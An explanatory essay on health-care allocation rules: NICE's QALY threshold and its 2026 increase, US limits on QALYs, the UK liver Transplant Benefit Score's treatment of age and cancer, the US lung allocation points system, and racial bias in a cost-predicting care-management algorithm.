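When NICE approves a drug, the NHS gets no extra money to pay for it, so other patients lose some care. If the aim is to get the most QALYs from the budget, the threshold should equal what it costs the NHS to produce a QALY elsewhere. If that figure is £15,000 and a drug costs £30 million, patients who take the drug might gain 1,000 QALYs while other patients lose 2,000 QALYs.

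In the best-known estimate, published in 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York concluded that the NHS produced a QALY for about £13,000. They compared areas of England that spent different amounts on conditions such as cancer and heart disease, estimated how many deaths the extra spending prevented, and extended the results to quality of life. In 2024 Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied a similar figure to the drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The drugs had produced about 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion. The same money could have produced about 5 million QALYs if it had been spent on other NHS care.

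These estimates are uncertain, particularly the step from deaths to quality of life. Drugs also tend to become much cheaper when their patents expire, so a drug that looks like poor value at its launch price may be worthwhile over several decades. But the true cost of a QALY elsewhere would have to be about twice the York estimate to justify even the lower end of the current range.

Nobody knows exactly who loses. People at the workshops were surprised by this, and some doubted that NICE could make ethical decisions without knowing. NICE has since called for research on which social groups bear the loss. Patients who need a new drug can campaign for it, but someone who waits longer for a mental health appointment is unlikely to connect the delay with spending on a cancer drug.

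### The higher threshold of 2026

The government announced the new threshold on 1 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 April 2026. The lower end of the range rose by 25 per cent, the figure press reports often give, and the upper end by 17 per cent. No government had changed the standard range since NICE began work in 1999. NICE could not raise the range alone, so ministers changed the regulations to let the health secretary set it.

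NICE said the reasons were better outcomes for patients and support for the life sciences sector and the wider economy. The health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards adds a more immediate reason in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (Edwards, 2026), writing that ministers agreed to spend more on new medicines in a deal with the United States to avoid tariffs that President Trump had threatened.

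NICE's formula leaves out benefits to industry and trade, so the government accounted for them by raising the price the NHS will pay for a QALY. A government may reasonably care about exports, but an appraisal measures the health a drug produces, and nobody has to show that the drug helps the economy enough to justify the higher price.

NICE expects the change to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. The makers of the other 70 or so can also ask for higher prices. The lung drug's maker could charge £8,000 more per patient at the top of the new range than at the top of the old one, for the same 1.6 QALYs. Edwards reports that the American deal will cost the NHS about £3 billion, largely through higher prices for branded medicines. According to York research she cites, the same sum could produce 618,000 QALYs if spent on prevention, about three times as many as it would if spent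 on treatment. That works out at about £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £15,000 for treatment.

The drug industry's trade body estimated in November 2026 that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate covers only the patients who gain. The head of AstraZeneca wants a further increase, but the health department said in May that it had no plans for one.

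### Restrictions in the United States

American law limits the use of QALYs because of the disability objection. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments in order to ration Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials said the plan, which relied partly on a telephone survey about quality of life, would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then barred Medicare, which insures older and some disabled people, from using QALYs or similar measures as a threshold for coverage or payment. *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025), by the campaign group PIPC, notes that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added further safeguards. When Medicare negotiates drug prices, it may not use research in a way that values extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life less than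 extending anyone else's.

Campaigners want to extend the 2010 ban to all federal health programmes. Two former members of Congress, one the parent of a child with Down syndrome and the other a person with epilepsy, argued for this in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026), objecting that Medicaid and the veterans' health system can still use such measures. Medicaid has faced some limits since May 2024, when the health department issued a rule that bars organisations receiving federal health funding from denying care by a measure that discounts life extension because of disability.

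The House of Representatives passed a wider ban in February 2024 by 211 votes to 208, according to Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’*, but it never became law. The vote split along party lines, although the Democrats' 2020 platform had also opposed denying disabled people coverage on the basis of QALYs. The Democrats objected to the words "similar measures" in the bill. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reports that a leading Democrat called the bill a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine cuts in drug prices. Republicans introduced a new version in June 2025. Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* records no action since the House sent it to committee the day it was introduced, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

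The dispute over wording matters because a public insurer still has to decide what a drug is worth. Equal-value life years would meet the disability objection as the campaigners state it, since they give every added year the same value. But if a court treated them as a "similar measure", officials would have to negotiate prices without either metric, and makers of expensive drugs would face less pressure to show how much health their products provide.

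## Scoring systems for donor livers in Britain and donor lungs in the United States

Britain and the United States both use scores to prioritise people waiting for an organ. A donated liver usually goes to one person, and whoever runs the waiting list knows who was next in line. By contrast, when NICE approves a drug, every eligible patient can have it, and nobody knows which other patients lose care to pay for it. The British liver score estimates how many extra days of life a transplant would bring over five years, without adjusting them for quality. The American lung score awards up to 100 points under nine headings, and the maximum for each heading is public.

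### Need, utility and benefit

According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS considered three goals for its national liver scheme. Each liver could go to the sickest person (need), the person likely to live longest after the operation (utility), or the person who would gain the most days of life (benefit). These correspond to the rules of need, outcome and gain that Das describes, and each can lead to a different recipient.

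Most national schemes rank patients by need. This approach is easy to explain and aims to minimise deaths on the waiting list, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live long after one. Germany adopted a sickest-first rule in 2006, ranking patients by three blood tests. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that the average severity score of patients receiving a liver then rose from 25 to 34. Patients with scores above 30 have lower survival rates after the operation, and overall survival after transplants in Germany fell.

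Allocating by utility gets the most life after surgery from each liver, but it favours people who are well enough to wait, and more of the sickest die. It also relies on predicting how long someone will live after a transplant, which is harder than predicting death without one. Benefit is a compromise between need and utility. It requires both predictions, and the British Liver Trust considers it the hardest of the three goals to check against results.

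In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later, the group recommended allocating livers by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life across the population.

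The group's instructions already included several value choices. They treated a death at 30 the same as a death at 65, did not mention how patients feel while they wait, and gave no credit for a long wait. The British Liver Trust explains that waiting time plays no part in most cases because research shows that it doesn't help achieve any of the three goals. That is a good reason if the goals are complete, but many people would think a patient who has waited three years has a stronger claim than an otherwise identical one who joined the list last week.

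### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The scheme began in March 2018. Until then, as *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) explains, livers went to transplant centres according to the region where the donor died. Now a computer compares patients across the country each time a liver becomes available, and calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each one:

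score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Each of the two numbers comes from a survival curve, which gives the probability that the patient will be alive after any number of days. Adding up the daily probabilities over five years, or 1,826 days, gives the expected days alive in that period. Suppose a patient's chance of being alive after a transplant falls steadily from 100 to 80 per cent over five years. The average is 90 per cent, so the expected survival is 1,643 days. If the same patient's chance without a transplant falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over two years, the expected survival is 365 days, and the score is the difference, 1,278.

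The model uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and the size of any tumours, and 6 about the donor. A patient can therefore rank first for one liver and fifth for the next. NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to the patient with the highest score if their blood group is suitable and their weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's.

Several groups are outside this ranking. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, followed by children with a rare liver cancer and people who need more than one organ. Others have conditions that do not shorten life enough to earn a high score but can make it miserable, such as an itch so severe that they cannot sleep. The computer randomly reserves livers for this group with a probability of 10 per cent, which matches the group's share of people joining the list, and ranks its members by waiting time. This rule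 is a separate judgement about fairness, added because a formula that counts only days of life gives these patients very little priority.

Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go first to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. Most centres pick the patient in greatest need. These livers are about twice as likely to fail as livers from donors who died of a brain injury.

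As a result, the score decides fewer cases than its prominence suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, counts 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. The score directed roughly 2,400 of these livers, a little over a third, to a named patient. Doctors can also turn down a liver on a patient's behalf if it seems unsuitable, and one patient received 34 offers.

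### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 researchers in Edinburgh published a test of how the score treats age. They used data on 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit whose chronic liver disease was severe enough to qualify for the waiting list, filled in the model's other inputs with synthetic data, and calculated each patient's score. They then compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 and over.

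| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD, a British score from blood tests) | 56 | 56 |
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Expected days without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from what subtraction would give, because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between the medians.)

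The older group's disease was no more severe, but its median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the gap came from survival without a transplant, which differed by 598 days between the groups, while survival with a transplant differed by 26 days. An older patient whose disease was too mild to qualify for the list could score high enough to expect an offer. Many younger patients needed a severity score above 60 to expect one. The American and continental European schemes the researchers used for comparison did not rank patients by age in this way.

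The five-year limit explains much of why a score meant to maximise years of life favours people of 65 over people of 30. A patient of 30 might live 3 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a patient of 65 might live 9 months without one and 12 years with one. Within the five-year limit, a transplant adds 2 years for the younger patient and 4 years and 3 months for the older one.

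| Period counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 4.25 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9.25 years |
| 20 years | 17 years | 11.25 years |
| No limit | 27 years | 11.25 years |

Under the five-year limit, both patients live for the whole period after a transplant, so the younger one gets no credit for the other 25 years. Their order then depends only on how soon each would die without a new liver. A ten-year limit would not change the order. In this example, the younger patient ranks above the older one only if the limit is longer than 14 years and 3 months.

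Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant. Expected survival with a transplant over those five years is therefore about four and a half years for most groups. The scheme is meant to allocate livers by benefit, but because it subtracts expected survival without a transplant from a nearly constant number, it has mostly allocated them by need, with age as one of the signs of need. This is a serious criticism, because counting survival after the operation was supposed to be the main advantage over the previous system.

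The developers chose five years because they had good data for that period and not for a longer one. The choice had roughly the same effect as a rule that years beyond the fifth do not matter. Nobody seems to have defended such a rule on its merits. In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned that the cap would understate how much younger patients stood to gain.

The public learned of the algorithm much later, in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had discovered by accident that it would decide her place in the queue. Doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She worked out how it treated age by trying different values in an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison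 and his team.

A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh results suggest that this was an overstatement, since they show younger patients with very severe disease reaching the front. The study also warns that doctors often give deteriorating patients a transplant, so the records do not show how long those patients would have lived without one. The prediction that a younger patient has 861 days left could therefore be too high or too low.

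### The case for ranking older patients first

The best defence of the score is that more livers will become available. Suppose the next suitable liver will come in a year, and that a 30-year-old patient can wait that long but a 65-year-old will die within nine months without a transplant. Both live if the older patient gets today's liver, but only the younger one does if the order is reversed. A rule based on how soon people will die can therefore save more of them than a rule based only on total years gained.

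But this depends on the second liver reaching the younger patient. When it arrives, the computer compares everyone again, and another 65-year-old who has since joined the list may rank higher. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a patient who waited over three years and spent much of that time too ill to do anything but nap on a sofa. Some people become too sick for surgery while they wait and have to leave the list. The prospect of later livers justifies giving urgent patients priority, but not ignoring what happens to someone who is repeatedly outranked.

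The results partly support the defence. The Edinburgh researchers accept that after 2018 more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and the death rate became similar across ages. The figures can't settle whether this was fairer than before, because people value deaths at different ages differently. Someone who thinks every patient should face the same risk of dying on the list, whatever their age, would see it as fairer. Others think a death at 30 is a greater loss than a death at 65, and would accept a somewhat higher death rate among older patients to prevent deaths among younger ones.

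The improvement is also less clear in the later monitoring data. In the years before the scheme, 10 or 11 per cent of adults who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since 2018 the annual figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly, which eases the concern that the score would direct livers to people who soon died.

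These comparisons cannot isolate the score's effect, because the NHS moved from regional to national sharing at the same time. That change would have helped very sick patients in badly supplied regions under almost any rule. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or a better measure of need, explains the lives saved. The pandemic also disrupted the scheme. For over three months in 2020, hospitals could give an offered liver to any patient, not only the one selected by the computer.

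### How cancer seemed to lengthen life

The score's first version also predicted that, if two patients were identical except that one had liver cancer, the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Any doctor would have found this absurd. Patients with cancer therefore appeared to need a liver less, and they rarely received one through the score in its first three years.

The developers had fitted one model to patients with cancer and another to patients without it, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the people in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, so the fault appeared only when researchers ran the same imaginary patient through both.

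NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital, although the statistics had suggested this mattered. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 update had worked as intended.

A reader who commented on the article by Narayanan and colleagues partly defended the original ranking, citing a letter in *The Lancet* in which Raj and colleagues point out that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and that their cancer may return if they have a transplant too early. Putting them lower on the list could then be right. That argument supports a lower score based on evidence about cancer, but it doesn't justify a model that predicts longer survival because somebody has a tumour.

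One remedy is to estimate benefit for everybody with a single model, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes. In the United States, by contrast, the imbalance has benefited liver cancer patients, who have waited less and died less often on the list than other patients, even after several policy changes meant to reduce their advantage. A common scale would make errors in either direction easier to find. According to the paper, however, some people are uncomfortable with basing treatment on predicted survival at all.

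### What the British review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes the recommendations in a draft from September 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in fairly young adults, so its members have a direct interest in how the score treats age.

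The draft proposed replacing the benefit score with one based on need, including risk of death, quality of life and other clinical factors. The calculation would no longer use age without adjusting it. Patients with cancer and those with conditions such as severe itching would join everyone else in a single system, and some diagnoses would earn fixed extra points. Patients would have a right of appeal and a tool for calculating their scores.

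The move from benefit to need is smaller than it sounds, because the existing score already ranks mainly by need. The change in how the score treats age could matter more. If the new score ignored age entirely, two patients with a severity score of 56 would tie, even though the current model predicts that one would live 263 days without a transplant and the other 861. Some older patients who would have received a liver under the present scheme would then die, and death rates might no longer be similar across ages.

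For related reasons, Narayanan and colleagues dislike simply dropping age. They prefer collecting better data, or setting limits that keep recipients' ages roughly in line with what society considers fair. The second approach would turn age balance into a constraint, and somebody would have to choose the balance. The draft's wording allows something similar, because its objection is only to using age "as an unadjusted variable".

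Quality of life will also be difficult to include in a score. PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack a validated way to measure it for people on the waiting list. If a questionnaire affects someone's chance of a liver, patients and their doctors also have a reason to report the worst plausible symptoms, and a blood test is harder to influence. Leaving quality of life out avoids that problem, but the score then counts years of exhaustion on the waiting list as no loss if the patient survives them.

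In November 2025, statisticians were examining what the recommendations would do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the Edinburgh study, and Mumford heads transplant statistics at NHS Blood and Transplant.

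Patients have reason to worry about delay, as PSC Support notes that agreed changes to the scheme had still not been made after more than five years. The charity wants centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system proves fair, because doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. Some of its members have relied on getting a transplant this way, although these livers are more likely to fail.

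### The American lung score

In the United States, the national transplant network ranked lung patients from 2005 by a Lung Allocation Score. The score took the number of days a patient was expected to live in the year after a transplant and subtracted twice the number expected in a year without one. A pure benefit score would have subtracted the days without a transplant only once, so the formula deliberately gave extra weight to need.

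Distance took priority over the score in that system. In its last version, most lungs went first to patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A patient 240 miles away could therefore get the lungs ahead of a much sicker patient 260 miles away. This cutoff created the same kind of jump as the four-hour limit in English emergency departments.

In March 2023 the network replaced the old score and the boundary with the Composite Allocation Score, which adds up points under nine headings.

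| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Blood type that limits the choice of donors | 5 |
| Antibodies that limit the choice of donors | 5 |
| Height that limits the choice of donors | 5 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
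| Low cost of transporting the lungs | 5 |
| Being close to the donor hospital | 5 |

The lung score lists need and utility separately, so anyone can see how much each can contribute. It also gives points for things that a calculation of days gained would leave out. Past donors get five points in recognition of their sacrifice, regardless of their own prospects. The 15 points for blood type, antibodies and height help patients whose biology would otherwise make them wait longer, which puts patients who would fit almost any donor at some disadvantage.

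Like any weighted sum, the points imply trade-offs between the factors they cover. If points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line over five years, each extra year is worth 5 points. A patient who joins the list at 17 then gets as many points for age as an adult would get for four more years of expected survival. The cost of transport can count for as much as one year of expected survival. Many people will think some of these factors count for too much, but they can work out the trade-offs with simple arithmetic.

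Need and utility each have a maximum of 25 points, but the scale for need covers one year and the scale for utility covers five. If both scales are straight lines, each extra day of expected survival without a transplant removes 0.068 points and each extra day after a transplant adds 0.014, so a day's difference in need counts five times as much as a day's difference in utility. In the old formula, which measured both over one year, it counted twice as much. Measuring need over two years, still with a maximum of 25 points, would halve the effect of each day of need. With a curved scale, the ratio would vary from patient to patient. The equal weights in the Human Development Index depend on their scales in the same way.

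### How the network chose the weights

While designing the score, the network invited transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public to compare the score's goals two at a time, saying which mattered more and by how much. This method, the analytic hierarchy process, turns the answers into weights. If a participant considers urgency twice as important as long-term survival and four times as important as short travel, and long-term survival twice as important as short travel, the weights for urgency, survival and travel are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57, 29 and 14 per cent. When someone's answers conflict, the method finds the weights that best fit the answers and measures how inconsistent the answers are.

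People who could not divide 100 points among nine headings can still compare them two at a time. The results also let a committee compare the views of surgeons and patients. But the participants volunteered and were not a representative sample of the public. People who run transplant programmes are much more likely to hear about such an exercise than people who may need a lung in ten years.

The question is also ambiguous, because whether urgency matters more than travel depends on how much of each is involved. Nearly everyone will choose urgency when asked to compare the two in general, but the committee needed to know, for example, whether a two-week difference in expected survival justifies flying a pair of lungs across several states. Rating urgency four times as important as travel does not answer that.

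The network therefore used computer simulations as well as the average of the answers. The simulations, which included work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how different weights would affect deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants and the distance that lungs travel. Choosing among predicted results seems a better way to set weights than asking people how important each factor is in the abstract, since people can recognise an outcome they find unacceptable. However, the accuracy of the simulations depends on their assumptions about which offers doctors would accept.

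### The blood type correction

Soon after the launch, type O patients' chances of a transplant fell compared with everyone else's. People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any type. The old system generally offered lungs to patients with the same blood type before those with a different but compatible type. The new system replaced that order with points meant to protect type O patients, but the points were too few, and patients of other types received more of the type O lungs.

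The network changed the rule in September 2023, about six months after the score came into use. It kept the maximum for blood type at five points but gave type O patients more of them. The weight and the points for each blood type had been public from the start, but few readers could have told from them how a small difference in points would affect thousands of offers. The network found the fault by monitoring who was getting lungs.

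Early monitoring found a higher rate of transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, though lungs travelled further. The number of lung transplants in the United States rose from about 2,700 in 2022 to more than 3,300 in 2024. The score probably explains only part of this increase, because more people donated lungs in those years and hospitals made greater use of machines that keep lungs healthy outside the body. A ranking determines who gets a lung, and it can increase the total only by finding patients for lungs that would otherwise go unused.

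### Whether published weights are better

The British time limit was public, and the patient group that criticised it in 2015 had read the proposal and was responding to an official consultation. The limit was hard to dispute because it looked like a technical detail. A proposal to give younger patients less credit for their future years would have started an argument immediately, but a statement that the model uses five years of data did not, even though the effect was similar. Narayanan and colleagues observe that official explanations of the score concentrated on the facts that go into it, whereas its treatment of younger patients depends largely on what it predicts.

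The American table makes that kind of accident less likely for the choices it lists. A committee that gives children 20 points has to say so, and a critic can propose 10. But the table alone doesn't show how much need counts relative to utility, because that also depends on the one-year and five-year scales.

Publishing the American weights has not shown that they are right, because no experiment can establish that a past donor deserves 5 points rather than 3. A fairer test is whether people who saw the consequences would accept the weights, but the comparison exercise did not test that directly. Publication did make the weights easier to correct. The network changed the points for blood type within months, while the fault in the British score's treatment of cancer lasted more than four years. This is partly because the two scores work differently. The network can change the points for blood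 type without changing the other eight headings, but age, cancer and blood tests interact in the British survival model, so changing one estimate can affect many patients in ways that are hard to foresee.

Making the weights easy to correct has a drawback, because every group of patients can see how many points it has and campaign for more. Groups backed by a charity will do this better. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that pressure from doctors and families has just won children in Britain higher priority for adult donor hearts, after they had been waiting five times as long as adults. The campaigners didn't need a table of weights, since the long waits were evidence enough. For a patient like Sarah Meredith, the most useful things to publish may be a calculator that shows how her position would change if she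 were 61 instead of 31, and the name of the person responsible for responding when the result looks wrong.

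## Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

The British liver score ranks patients by predicted survival, which is at least part of what a transplant is for. Many American health systems have used predicted medical spending to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programme is expensive, so places are limited. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score from a widely used algorithm.

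### How a predictive model gets its goal

A predictive model learns from past records. Each record contains inputs x, such as age and diagnoses, and a label y, the recorded quantity that the designers want to predict. Training is a search for the function h whose predictions come closest to the labels, for example by minimising the average of

(y − h(x))²

This average is the model's objective function, and it does not depend on how the prediction will be used. If the designers choose next year's medical bills as the label, the model learns to predict bills, whether an insurer uses the result to set premiums or a hospital uses it to decide who gets a nurse.

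Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and will cost her insurer $12,000 next year. The other has two jobs and no car, misses appointments and will cost $7,000. A model that predicts both figures exactly will rank the first woman higher, so she gets the last remaining place on the programme.

### Sicker at the same score

The algorithm in the 2019 study used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

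Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked the scores to medical records and insurance claims. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted a patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Earlier studies suggest that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6 per cent difference in death rates, and the diabetes gap to a 30 per cent difference.

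Black patients in the study cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They generated less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients from getting care, and that distrust and discrimination also play a part. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. For the country as a whole, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that access to insurance and socioeconomic status are central to racial differences in health spending.

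To estimate how many Black patients the ranking had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation used health records from the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no hospital has when it makes the choice. Training a model to predict health changed the share by much less.

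### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

The algorithm predicted medical spending well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would therefore have passed a conventional validity check.

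The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. Counting the places given to each group would not have revealed it. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the cutoff, because they were sicker on average and cost somewhat more in total.

More data or a better model of spending would not have removed the bias. If less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are. Spending was a poor guide to need before anyone used it to allocate care, and nobody had manipulated the bills, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain this failure.

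### Three labels and what each assumes

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows what share of all spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions belonged to the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
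| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that uses total cost treats the programme as a way to manage its most expensive patients. A dollar spent on a planned hip replacement counts as much as a dollar spent on an emergency admission, though a nurse's phone calls are much more likely to prevent the admission. Avoidable cost covers only emergency visits and hospital stays, so it suits a programme meant to prevent crises, but it misses people who suffer at home without going to hospital.

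The third label, the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year, suits a programme for the sickest patients, regardless of what their care costs. Its weighting is crude, though, because an underactive thyroid counts as much as heart failure.

The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting total cost. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that care management doesn't reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents sudden deteriorations, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

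Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent that would be expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

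Each of the three models is best at finding patients who score high on the label it was trained to predict, so which model is most accurate depends on which label is used to judge them. Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions selects patients who account for less of the spending but more of the illness, and nearly doubles the share who are Black. Whether this is an improvement depends on the programme's purpose.

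Predicting a poor label more accurately can also make the selection worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict spending. One had 128 inputs describing patients' current health. The other had those plus 22 more, covering past spending and demographic details such as race. They then checked how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the programme's capacity, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these patients, and more Black patients.

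Among people with the same illnesses, those who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, partly because they find it easier to get care. Adding inputs such as past spending therefore improves the prediction of spending but makes the ranking reflect illness less closely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is correlated in opposite directions with the label (here, spending) and the outcome that matters (here, illness). Designers need to know something about that outcome to apply this rule, and they have to rely on assumptions if nobody has recorded it.

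Even a perfect prediction of illness would not show whom the programme helps. The hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Suppose the programme cuts one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 60 to 55 per cent, and another's from 30 to 15 per cent. A model that predicts hospital stays would rank the first patient higher, although the programme lowers the second patient's risk by three times as many percentage points. Need may still justify choosing the first patient, as it does with donor livers, but the hospital should not describe that choice as getting the most benefit from its nurses. To estimate benefit, it would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

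### Accuracy or welfare as the aim

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, argue that a model trained for accuracy already has a social welfare function. It values a correct prediction equally for everyone and gives every person the same weight. They propose to replace this with an objective that designers state openly:

welfare = average of w(x) × u(x, y)

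Here u is how much a person benefits from the decision that follows the prediction, and w is a welfare weight chosen by whoever is responsible for the policy.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients are about to become seriously ill. Model A is right about only 4 of those 10 but all 90 of the others. Model B is right about 9 of the 10 and 81 of the others. Model A is more accurate, with 94 correct predictions against 90. But if a correct prediction is worth five times as much for a patient who is about to become ill, A scores 110 and B scores 126. B scores higher whenever that multiple is above 1.8. The multiple has to reflect the harm of missing a sick patient and the cost of sending nurses to people who don't need them, and it can't be derived from any measure of accuracy.

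Rosenfeld and Xu also want models to account for scarcity and for people's own choices. In their main example, a school offers extra help with an exam that pupils must pass to graduate, and trains a model to predict which pupils the help would benefit. This approach distinguishes benefit from need but ignores how much passing would matter to each pupil. Some selected pupils may not turn up, and others may try to look more suitable than they are.

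They consider several objections, including the view that greater accuracy will eventually solve these problems. They reply that better predictions do not create more places. A more serious objection is that engineers should only build accurate models and leave officials to decide how to use them. The 2019 case partly supports this, because Obermeyer and colleagues could reduce the bias by changing the label, without a new training method. But it also shows that officials cannot leave the choice of label to the engineers, since that choice determines much of the policy.

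A welfare objective does not prevent designers from choosing a bad proxy. If they measure u by a patient's expected cost, the new formula will favour the same patients as the old one. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that welfare economics has its own problems, including the difficulty of comparing benefits between people, an objection Robbins raised in 1932.

A follow-up, *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026), proposes asking people how much an accurate prediction is worth to them. Everyone has a reason to exaggerate, so the method uses an auction to elicit these values before training the model. But if people bid with their own money, the rich can outbid the poor for accuracy, as they can for safety when regulators rely on willingness to pay.

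### What changed after the study

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, still without using race in the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The researchers hoped the test would lead to changes in a later version of the product.

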